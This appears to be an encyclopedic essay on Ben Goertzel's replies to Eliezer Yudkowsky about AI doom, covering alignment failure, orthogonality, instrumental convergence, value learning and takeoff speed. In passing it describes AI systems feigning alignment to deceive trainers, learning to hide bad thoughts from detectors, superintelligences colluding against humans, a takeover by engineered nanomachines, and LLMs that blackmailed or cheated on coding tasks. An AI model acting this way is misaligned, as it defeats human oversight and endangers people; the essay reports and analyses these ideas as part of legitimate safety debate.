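# Ben Goertzel's replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI doom

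## Yudkowsky's case and the history of Goertzel's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel have disagreed since about 2000 over what will happen when people build machines more intelligent than themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and reason across domains at about the human level or above. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. Goertzel agrees that it could, but denies that anyone has shown this to be likely.

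Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and researcher who never attended college. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Goertzel holds a doctorate in mathematics and has spent most of his career trying to build AGI. According to his résumé, *Goertzel CV May 2021*, he was chief technology officer of the New York company Webmind from 1997 to 2001, managing more than 80 scientists and engineers. He went on to run Novamente from 2001, the open-source AGI project OpenCog from 2008 and SingularityNET, a decentralized platform for AI services, from 2017. He also founded an annual research conference on AGI.

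### Shared history

Goertzel and Yudkowsky got to know each other in the late 1990s, mostly online, through the Extropy list, an email list about life extension, mind uploading and thinking machines. Goertzel described those years in a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. One camp on the list expected humans, with some upgrades, to stay in charge. Goertzel and Yudkowsky belonged to another camp, perhaps a tenth of the list by Goertzel's estimate, which thought that far greater intelligence than a human's was possible. The SL4 list (for "Shock Level Four"), which opened in February 2000, grew out of that second camp.

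In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind and urged the company to stop, or failing that to think hard about safety. In his October 2025 essay, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel adds that Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI. Goertzel calls this a contradiction that has persisted for decades. The charge seems weaker than he makes it, because someone who believes that only a carefully designed AGI will be safe can consistently work on the design and ask everyone else to wait. The two stayed on good enough terms for Yudkowsky to contribute a chapter to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection that put the term into circulation. Goertzel, who edited the book, dates it to 2005.

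Goertzel was also SIAI's Director of Research for a time, but his accounts of when differ. The 2025 essay places this in the "early aughts". In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he took the title when SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog, which he dated to 2008. Other records support the 2010 account to within about a year. An announcement for *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* already lists him as director of research, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also has him starting in 2007. SIAI's money arrived in January 2008, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. A university profile, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, still gave him the title when he was preparing a conference for March 2009. He had given it up by October 2010, but the exact year is uncertain.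 The timeline gives 2010 but cites only his blog post, which doesn't include a year.

The job involved less than its title suggested. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he never directed any research at SIAI apart from OpenCog, and that he gave up the title after the institute, under a new president, decided the project was outside its focus. He stayed on as an adviser. So he knew the institute's people and ideas firsthand, but he did not lead its work on making AI safe.

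### From Friendly AI to ruin

SIAI began as an attempt to build the kind of AI that MIRI now wants nobody to build. Until 2006, its official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI designed to stay reliably good for humans as it improves itself. In *Superintelligence*, a journal article reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) remembers the Yudkowsky of those years as more excited than frightened. Yudkowsky hoped to solve the problem himself before anyone else built an unfriendly AGI, and some of his admirers said he might be the only person alive smart enough to do it.

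According to Goertzel, this hope faded because it was hard to say clearly what "friendly to humans" means, and hard to make an AGI keep its friendly goals while it rewrites itself into something beyond human comprehension. Timelines says that Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. SIAI cancelled Flare in 2003. By 2010 the institute's mission had changed from developing safe AGI to developing the theory of it, and in 2013 MIRI turned to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

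Yudkowsky was already gloomy some years before 2022, when the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The best arrangement he could imagine was a well-paid Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could work without publishing results that brought the end closer. He said that even this would not let him relax, and that he saw roughly zero hope of it happening. MIRI now says that its efforts have failed and that human extinction is the default outcome, and it calls for AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem.

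### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky set out his reasons for expecting AI doom in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He calls its 43 numbered points a poorly organized list of rants, but most of them belong to a single argument.

The argument concerns alignment, which usually means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky asks for much less. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, the problem is hard because people won't have the chance to fail and try again.

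Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failures, and they still can with weak AI systems. But above some level of capability, he says, a misaligned system kills everyone, so nobody can fix it and try again. What researchers learned from the weak systems must therefore hold for the strong one without having been tested on it. They also have limited time, because chips and algorithms spread. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can. A careful developer who builds only weak, safe systems does not stop the others. Yudkowsky concludes that whoever builds AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He says that he does not advocate this and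 uses it to show how much power such an act requires, which is too much for the system to be safe merely because it is weak.

Yudkowsky next argues that developers can train a system only by rewarding or penalizing the behaviour they see, and that they must do this in conditions where a mistake is survivable. The system must then behave well in conditions where a mistake would be fatal, and some problems will first appear there. For example, only a system clever enough to know that it could defeat its makers has to choose whether to do so. A system that pretends to be aligned to deceive its trainers also earns the same score as one that is aligned, so developers cannot use the score to tell them apart. Even honest human raters make systematic errors, and a system that learns their ratings perfectly also learns those errors.

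This rests on a more general claim that training on outward behaviour does not determine inner goals. Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized people only for passing on their genes, yet people do not pursue that goal as such. The break came late, after people had developed general intelligence and were clever enough to invent contraception. He admits that this is one data point, but defends relying on it because it is the only observed case in which an outer process of optimization produced a general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but it is weak grounds for near-certainty about a different process. He also notes the reply that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, passes more information to the learner than natural selection does.

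Yudkowsky then argues for what he calls the central result, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which a learner can use to correct it, so learners of many kinds are pushed toward the same true picture of the world. Nothing similar corrects a goal, because one that matches the intended goal in every training case but differs elsewhere produces no error for training to fix. In new situations, the system stays competent but may not pursue the intended goal.

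Yudkowsky considers two ways to align an AI. Developers could try to give it exactly the values that humanity would hold on reflection, but he thinks these are too complicated to teach on a first try. Or they could make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and switch it off. Corrigibility conflicts with almost any goal, since an agent that is switched off achieves nothing, and he reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow it. He argues that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches the system to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He also thinks that having several superintelligences check one another would fail, because they could make deals with one another that leave humans out.

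The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity. In his illustration, it emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins, which produces microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He presents this as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, so doubts about the nanotechnology do not refute him unless they also apply to every other route. Goertzel does not contest this step. He told Shapira that AI below human level could kill everybody too, for instance through faulty code connected to military weapons.

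In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI present the case to general readers. They also cite evidence that Yudkowsky did not have in 2022, from the behaviour of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their examples include models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks and drove users into delusion. They argue that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques. In his 2025 essay, Goertzel accuses them of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible", but their claim is limited to such techniques. This limit matters for Goertzel because he doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI at all, and Hyperon, the AGI system his teams are building, has a very different design. Some of Yudkowsky's points about training may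 not carry over to Hyperon, but his point about the first critical try applies to any dangerous system, whatever its design.

### Goertzel's replies

Goertzel's main statements on the subject span sixteen years.

- October 2010: the blog post gives the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety will very probably end the human race, and objects that its supporters have shown only that this could happen.
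- 2012: in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, he professes great enthusiasm for logic and science but says that some people overestimate the power of rational thought.
- 2015: the journal article argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the dangers of one kind of AI, the kind that maximizes a reward, for dangers of AI in general.
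- 2022: in a talk, *Open Ended vs Closed Minded Conceptions of Superintelligence*, he contends that a superintelligence is more likely to be an open-ended, evolving system than an obsessive optimizer of one goal.
- April 2023: an article dates from the weeks after Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development.
- October 2025: the essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that the outcome depends on things people can influence, namely an AGI's design, its owners and the first uses they put it to.
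- 2026: in the debate with Shapira he says he has tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably become compassionate, and has not quite managed it.

None of these is a reply to *AGI Ruin*, and Goertzel seems never to have written one. The abstract of his 2022 talk doesn't mention the essay or Yudkowsky. No post title in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, from October 2022 to October 2025 suggests a reply, though a May 2024 post attacks the idea of provably safe AGI. Other researchers did respond to the essay, including DeepMind's alignment team.

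In 2010, Goertzel complained that nobody had laid out a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, so he had to construct one himself. Its first premise was that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. He was still answering that premise in 2025, pointing out that nobody will build AGI by drawing minds at random. Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* is about what training does to systems that people are deliberately trying to make safe, and it does not use the random-mind premise.

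### The six tenets of 2015

Goertzel came closest to a point-by-point comparison in the 2015 article, where he reduced the shared position of Yudkowsky and Bostrom to six claims:

1. Known physics very likely permits superintelligence.
2. A very likely path to it is a machine that can improve itself.
3. Humans will usually find the later course of such a machine very hard to predict.
4. A human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably, in time, stop pursuing them.
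5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
6. Quite likely this would end the human race, because the machine would have no more reason to care about people than builders have to care about the ants under a construction site.

Goertzel tended to agree with the first four claims and partly with the fifth, but "not so much" with the sixth. He said this put him very close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky by the standards of most people, who would doubt even the first claim.

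Goertzel concedes a lot by accepting the fourth claim. Five years earlier, he had doubted that an AGI with roughly human values would rapidly lose its respect for them, and had called human values fairly robust. His later position is closer to Yudkowsky's, but it is compatible with the earlier one, since goals can change slowly without turning hostile, and Goertzel expects human values to keep changing too.

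Goertzel answered the sixth claim mainly by arguing that humans cannot know what would happen. He said sufficiently advanced AGIs might go elsewhere and leave people alone, and that humans can no more judge the odds of this than ants can predict what a civilization arriving on their continent will do to their colonies. This is a fair objection to anyone who is sure of extinction, but it gives no reason to expect survival. Later in the same article he made a stronger case against an earlier step in the argument, questioning whether AGIs that people have built, taught and lived with would become indifferent to them at all.

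## Would a superintelligence care about people?

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagree about what a superintelligence would want and how much people can determine that through building and teaching it.

### Random minds and raised minds

Goertzel conceded in 2025 that a random mind would probably not care about humans. But he expects people to build "mind children" that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He had already argued in 2015 that the descendants of such systems won't be random either, since contact with people and the physical world will shape them as they change. He told Shapira that a random child wouldn't love him, but his own children aren't random, because he raised them.

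Shapira then separated three claims: that some possible superintelligence has terrible values, that a large share of possible ones do, and that people will build one with such values. Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was unsure about the second, and agreed that only the third really matters.

Yudkowsky supports that third claim in *AGI Ruin* by arguing that training does not determine inner goals. He and Soares make the same point in their 2025 book when they say that developers grow modern AIs rather than craft them. So a mind produced by long and careful work can be nothing like a random mind and still want something its makers never intended.

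Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. TurnTrout, an alignment researcher, rejects the essay's inference from evolution to AI training. He thinks that splitting alignment into finding the right training objective and producing an inner goal that matches it turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. The example also supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to, because most parents love their children, which is close to what selection favoured. Evolution gives good reason to expect some mismatch between training and goals, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch would be or whether humans would survive it.

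### Orthogonality and stupid goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Goertzel replied in 2015 that classical thermodynamics also allows, in principle, your head to turn into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao's writings, but nobody worries about that because it is extremely unlikely. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe.

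Muehlhauser had already pressed Goertzel on this in 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Their example was a superintelligence whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only when judged by Goertzel's own goals. Both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, so a highly intelligent machine could have this one. Muehlhauser also doubted that the machine would decide to change its goal, since it would judge the change by the goal it already had.

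Goertzel gave a reason to doubt that such a machine could exist. He said that pursuing explicit goals takes so much computation that real minds probably run partly on processes no explicit goal directs, and that these processes could make a mind drift from some goals toward others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that it would drift away from Mickey Mouse. He also tried to define a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its goals. This definition makes it nearly a tautology that such systems avoid stupid goals, and it doesn't help anyone identify those goals.

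In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel replied that Bostrom gave no evidence for this, and that a machine with such a simple goal would very likely lose it once it interacted with the real world. A reader of the dialogue objected that some people happily spend their lives on pi. That is a fair point against Goertzel's intuition, though such people also care about other things.

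Examples like these make Goertzel's position look stronger than it is, because a superintelligence doesn't need a ridiculous goal to be dangerous. It could have rich and changing interests and still want the Earth's matter and energy for them. To rule this out, Goertzel would have to show that intelligence tends to bring concern for humans. In 2010 he said only that great intelligence might come with a sense of connection to the universe that discourages squashing other minds, and he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. But the orthogonality thesis alone does not make any outcome likely. Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis is "dishonest and misleading" even if true, because what matters is the probability of each combination of intelligence and goals.

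### Instrumental convergence

Yudkowsky's side also appeals to the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that seeks these things could come into conflict with people whether its final goal is sensible or silly.

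In the second 2012 dialogue, Goertzel agreed that means such as survival and acquiring resources would help with a wide range of goals, but denied that many agents would therefore pursue them. He thought this step assumed a process like natural selection, with AIs competing to survive. Muehlhauser replied that it assumes only planning. He argued that an intelligent system works out how to reach its goals, so it will notice that resources and survival help, and will look for ways around any rule that stops it from pursuing them. They did not settle the matter, but Muehlhauser's reply seems right on this point, because an AI can have a reason to acquire resources even if it has no rivals.

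Goertzel's better objection is that the thesis is vague. In 2015 he asked whether a "broad spectrum" of agents means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and said that nobody knows enough to give even a rough estimate. He compared Bostrom to a dog who assumes that all future super-dogs will care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields. He also argued that if AGIs did compete, the winners might be those that cared nothing for their own survival or their old goals, because a system that is free to build any successor has more ways to win than one that insists on a successor like itself. This counts against two items on Bostrom's list, but it should not reassure humans much, since a contest to build the most powerful successor would still reward taking resources.

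Later work has given Goertzel some support. *The Veto Variable*, which itself builds on the thesis, reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found a bias toward preserving one's desires and toward choices that leave more options open later, but not toward self-preservation. Gallow concluded that the odds of an agent's choices promoting its own survival are no better than even. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the picture of an agent as a single optimizer governed by one overriding goal. Language models learn from texts that express many different human values, and the paper contends that having many values helps an intelligence adapt to an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to give up that variety. If so, an AI obsessed with one thing is less likely, though an AI with many values could still rank human survival low among them.

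### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel disagrees most deeply with the idea that intelligence consists in optimizing anything. He draws on David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, who describe open-ended intelligence as a process in which many interacting parts reach higher and higher levels of coordination without any goal fixed in advance. In Goertzel's version, such a system has two drives. Individuation is the drive to keep itself going as a distinct individual, and self-transcendence is the drive to grow beyond its present form and understanding.

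Goertzel pointed out in 2015 that people's goals shift constantly and have limited influence on what they do. He agreed that one could perhaps describe any finite system as maximizing some mathematical function, but compared this to the epicycles in Ptolemy's ancient model of the planets, which described their motions with circles moving on circles. A growing child learns to get what it wants, and also comes to want fundamentally different things. Goertzel thinks an AGI locked into its original goals could not develop this way.

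Goertzel applies this to the best-known example in the field, an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. He writes in *Open-Ended Motivations* that no open-ended intelligence would do this, because it would destroy itself in the process without becoming anything greater. He doesn't call a paperclip maximizer impossible, but he says it would be better to class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, than as a general intelligence. Changing the label doesn't make the machine less likely or less deadly.

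The theory also fits badly with Goertzel's criticism of Bostrom. In 2015 he suspected that self-preservation was a biological idea that advanced AGIs might leave behind. Yet in *Open-Ended Motivations* he says the essence of individuation is survival under uncertain conditions with limited resources. That makes self-preservation one of an AGI's basic drives and may give the AGI a reason to want more resources.

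Shapira asked Goertzel, in effect, whether an open-ended superintelligence would be safer for humans. Goertzel found the question odd, since he thinks all complex self-organizing systems have the drive to transcend themselves. On the whole he said yes, because the alternative is to permanently fix the 2026 values of one slice of humanity in a very powerful system. That is a good argument against freezing an AI's values, but it doesn't show that an AI whose values can change will keep caring about people. Goertzel himself writes that one can often identify an open-ended system's goals in hindsight, but generally can't foresee what they will be after it has transformed itself. So his theory mostly makes the outcome harder to predict, which weakens Yudkowsky's grounds for being confident of doom but gives little reason to be confident that people would survive.

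Shapira then argued that AIs will keep getting better at steering the world toward what they want, and that humans live in the same world. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every playground game, but that this hardly sums up his life. His comparison leaves out that the children are safe with him because he cares about them.

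Under Goertzel's approach, designers have to add compassion to an AGI's motivation rather than rely on open-endedness to supply care for people. *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems* proposes organizing that motivation along two axes. One runs from individuation to self-transcendence, and the other from acceptance (calm about how things turn out) to compassion (active effort to improve them).

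### Fragile values and the two "volitions"

If designers must add compassion, they need a way to convey what people value. Yudkowsky holds that human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may not be good enough. Bostrom illustrates the problem with an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, and another that is told to make them happy and puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

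Goertzel answered in 2010 that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. That variation is among people with similar brains and bodies, so it is little evidence about Yudkowsky's concern, which is what happens when a different kind of mind learns an incomplete version of human values. Goertzel's 2015 reply is stronger. He accepted that short summaries of human values make sense only to people who share the human background, but he saw this as a problem for AIs that maximize an explicitly stated function. He suggested that an AI might instead absorb values implicitly by living and working with people. He acknowledged that it could still learn the wrong lessons, or behave well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. Yudkowsky's objection in *AGI Ruin*, that human values are too complicated to teach on a first try, applies to this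 method too.

Yudkowsky's early proposal for specifying values was Coherent Extrapolated Volition. An AI would work out what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought more clearly and had discussed their values at length, and would act on that. In 2010 Goertzel called the idea "incredibly infeasible", though great science fiction. He suggested Coherent Aggregated Volition, which would combine people's current values into a consistent whole, without extrapolating to what they would want if they were wiser. This would require less of the AI but keep more of people's present mistakes. Goertzel said his alternative was neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalized.

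Goertzel's and Yudkowsky's views have since moved closer. Yudkowsky now considers extrapolated volition far out of reach for a first AGI. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, writes that AGIs refining their values in close collaboration with diverse human communities would come fairly near to extrapolated volition.

### Proof and parenting

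Goertzel also doubted in 2010 that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, and physicists may revise the laws that connect the model to a real machine. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly to humans" into a precise statement to prove. He also suspected that any powerful mind running on realistic hardware must be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM, a design for a superintelligence that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, came closer to provable safety than anything SIAI had published. But GOLEM would need far too much computing power to build.

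These are strong objections to SIAI's position in 2010, when it wanted a proof, but they don't answer Yudkowsky's position in 2022, when he would accept better than even odds of avoiding a massacre. Goertzel also shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about simpler safeguards. In the 2024 paper, Goertzel rejects unchangeable code, built-in guardrails and AIs that guard other AIs, at least for systems at the human level or beyond. He writes that an adaptable system would find ways around its fixed parts, or would persuade or bribe someone to change them.

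His alternative is to raise AGIs well. In the first 2012 dialogue, he expected a finished OpenCog to start as an "idiot savant childlike mind" and learn about the world from people, much as children do. He was more specific with Shapira, saying developers should build a system around its motivations, equip it to understand itself and others, make compassion one of its top-level goals, and then work with it on useful projects as it matures. He thinks this is no harder than other major feats of engineering, and that the real difficulty is funding it. As evidence, he mentioned his three adult children, whom he called "pretty nice people".

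Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion comes from upbringing and how much is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is inborn and that upbringing draws it out, and said that an AI's designers would have to build in the equivalent. That concession brings back the original problem. Parents don't have to design this capacity in their children, and Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to give an AI a substitute for it.

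### What language models show

In his 2025 essay, Goertzel claimed that LLMs have already shown Yudkowsky's model to be too simple. He saw a link between intelligence and values in LLMs, to a limited extent. He saw the same link in animals, since mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. He added that developers can influence what LLMs do through training, which "hints that value learning is tractable".

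These two claims are in tension. If developers can train equally capable models to behave in different ways, then a model's level of intelligence doesn't determine its values, which is roughly the orthogonality thesis. The comparison with animals is also weak evidence about machines. Mammals evolved to care for their young, so their warmth may come from that history rather than from intelligence.

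The claim about training is better supported. Developers clearly can change how a model behaves, which should surprise anyone who thought that machines could learn nothing about human values. But Yudkowsky predicts failure only in situations that training did not cover. He and Soares cite cases of blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, which are failures of the kind he describes, though at a survivable scale. Neither the successes nor these failures show how a superintelligence would behave.

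Goertzel's own experiments have produced failures too. OmegaCLAW, a prototype his team was testing in 2026, combines an LLM with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. He told Shapira that it tries to do what its user wants but sometimes misunderstands completely and does something else, and that it occasionally breaks itself by editing its own code. His team then had it test changes on a clone first. These were accidents in a weak system, and Goertzel had not yet added the motivational system that he expects to make his AGIs compassionate, so they don't refute his approach. But he also had no results showing that it works.

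### Would good values last?

An AGI that began with good values might lose them as it rewrote itself, but Goertzel has become more confident that something important would last. In 2015 he thought that superintelligent AGIs would probably leave their explicit goals behind, though those goals might serve as scaffolding in the early stages. Goertzel (2020) worried that small errors could add up as an AGI repeatedly replaced its goals with improved versions, but tentatively concluded that a very powerful AGI might keep its goals roughly the same "in spirit". By 2026 he had what he called a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate. These positions are partly compatible, since an AGI could drop the particular goals its programmers wrote and keep a general concern for others.

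Goertzel's December 2024 paper seems to be the nearest published version of the mathematics, though it predates the work he described to Shapira and deals with goals in general. In it he proposes "metagoals", goals about how a system's other goals may change. One type keeps the goals steady, and another lets them change only gradually. Goertzel represents an AGI as a probability distribution over the states it could be in, and a period of self-modification as a function F that turns the present distribution into a later one. A fixed point is a distribution that F leaves unchanged, so the system may go on modifying itself while its overall pattern of behaviour, including its goals, stays the same.

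Goertzel uses two theorems about when fixed points exist. The Contraction Mapping Theorem applies if F brings any two distributions x and y closer together by at least a set proportion. In symbols, d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y), where d measures distance and c is less than 1. F then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated self-modification leads to it from any starting point. Schauder's theorem only requires that F be continuous, meaning that small changes in the system have small effects, and that it keep the system within a suitably bounded set of possibilities. The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but gives no method for finding one, so Goertzel proposes that the AGI search for an approximate fixed point. He only sketches the proofs, and says the conditions may be tricky to meet in practice.

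Neither theorem is about compassion. If F were a contraction over all possible AGIs, a kind AGI and a cruel one would end up with the same goals, but the theorem wouldn't establish whether those goals were kind. To prove that a kind AGI stays kind, Goertzel would have to apply the theorem to kind AGIs alone. He would first need to show that self-modification never makes a kind AGI unkind, which is most of what a sceptic doubts. Goertzel raises a related question in *Goals That Grow Back*, where he asks whether persistence is the same as goodness or "just stubbornness".

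In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that many different sets of goals are stable when a mind reflects on them, and he fears that the first superintelligence will have a bad one. Goertzel has no argument that rules this out. He told Shapira that he had not found even a "rigorous just-so story" in which an AGI that starts out nasty probably becomes kind. If goals last, it matters a great deal which ones an AGI has when it becomes superintelligent.

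Goertzel's mathematics is weakest for systems of barely human intelligence, for which he found no proof that good goals would survive. He explained that a superintelligence might simulate the effects of a change to its own code before making it, but a barely human-level system can't model itself and the world well enough to do so. The 2024 paper gives an example of a flexible design in which an AGI may set aside both kinds of metagoal if it sees no other way to survive or grow. An AGI in serious conflict with humans could be in that position.

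## How fast would superintelligence arrive?

Goertzel has no proof that good goals would survive in an AGI of barely human intelligence, so it matters how long AGIs stay at that level. If they stay there for decades, people can study them, correct them and argue about what to do next. People would not have that time in a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which an AI improves itself and rises very rapidly from roughly human level to superintelligence.

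### The arithmetic of 1996

As a teenager, Yudkowsky gave a simple version of the idea in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Goertzel quoted in 2015. Human engineers were doubling computing speed every two years. If AIs as fast as humans took over the work, the first doubling would still take two years, but the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next one in a year. The doublings after that would take six months, then three months, then six weeks.

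The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After three and a half years, the AIs are eight times as fast as at the start. A day and a half before the four years are up, they are about a thousand times as fast. At four years their speed would be infinite, which is physically impossible, so the sum marks the point where extrapolation breaks down. Yudkowsky expected computers to match the brain's raw processing power in 2021 and wanted it to happen sooner. In *Sites*, his announcement of the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

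The four-year total holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes r times as much work as the last, the total becomes 4/(2 − r) years, provided r is less than 2. With r at 1.5, the total is eight years. With r at 2, every doubling takes two years and there is no takeoff. Progress does get harder in some fields. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that chess programs gained strength in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

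By 2001 Yudkowsky had repudiated parts of his 1996 essay, and he later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018 and asked how much faster they would improve their chips. The essay's arithmetic requires their work to speed up in proportion to their computers' speed, but he did not think it would.

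### How much Yudkowsky's case depends on speed

Yudkowsky still expected a hard takeoff for other reasons. In 2008 he thought it would probably take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that once AIs can do AI research, each improvement helps produce the next, and only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would keep the process slow and smooth. One reader replied that someone who can't make quantitative predictions has no basis for allowing a day and ruling out six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Yudkowsky's range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

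In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If some of the neutrons had not been delayed, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and nobody knows its value. Yudkowsky acknowledged the evidence from chess, but gave more weight to human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence. He added that a hard takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

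By 2025 Yudkowsky was saying that his conclusion does not depend on speed. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, calls a very fast takeoff "decently likely", but the argument needs only that AIs keep improving until they surpass people. Speed affects how soon people have to act. A human brain is much like a chimpanzee's but three or four times larger, so a modest change can have enormous effects, and nobody knows how close AI is to a similar threshold.

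This is only partly convincing, because although a slow takeoff would still end with a first system that could kill everyone, people would reach it after years of work on systems nearly as capable. A reader of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, objected that its conclusions effectively depend on a very fast takeoff, and asked about a three-year period of work with near-human AGIs. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open. To be nearly certain of doom, Yudkowsky needs either a fast takeoff or a good reason to think the extra years wouldn't help.

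### Goertzel's shrinking interval

Goertzel has never ruled out a hard takeoff. In 2010, he said it was possible and that he couldn't estimate the odds, but he thought it very unlikely before an AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual.

Goertzel has since become more specific about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AGI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a technological singularity in 2045. In 2015 Goertzel expected human-level AGI within one or two decades and thought the singularity would follow much sooner than the 16 years Kurzweil predicted. In *Don’t Shut Down AI Development* (2023), he estimated that an AGI with a smart human's ability in computer science, mathematics and engineering would need "at most a few years" to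 massively upgrade itself. In 2026 he told Shapira that he expected human-level AGI around 2029, though 2027 or 2032 was possible. He expected significantly superhuman AI six to twelve months after that, and AI far beyond that in another year or two.

Goertzel's 2010 remarks were about when a takeoff could begin, not how long it would last, so none of this contradicts them. His view is close to Yudkowsky's on this question, and he told Shapira that he had long been "more of the foom mentality" than Kurzweil. His dates deserve some caution, since around 2007 he gave talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", though he says the world didn't try until ChatGPT appeared.

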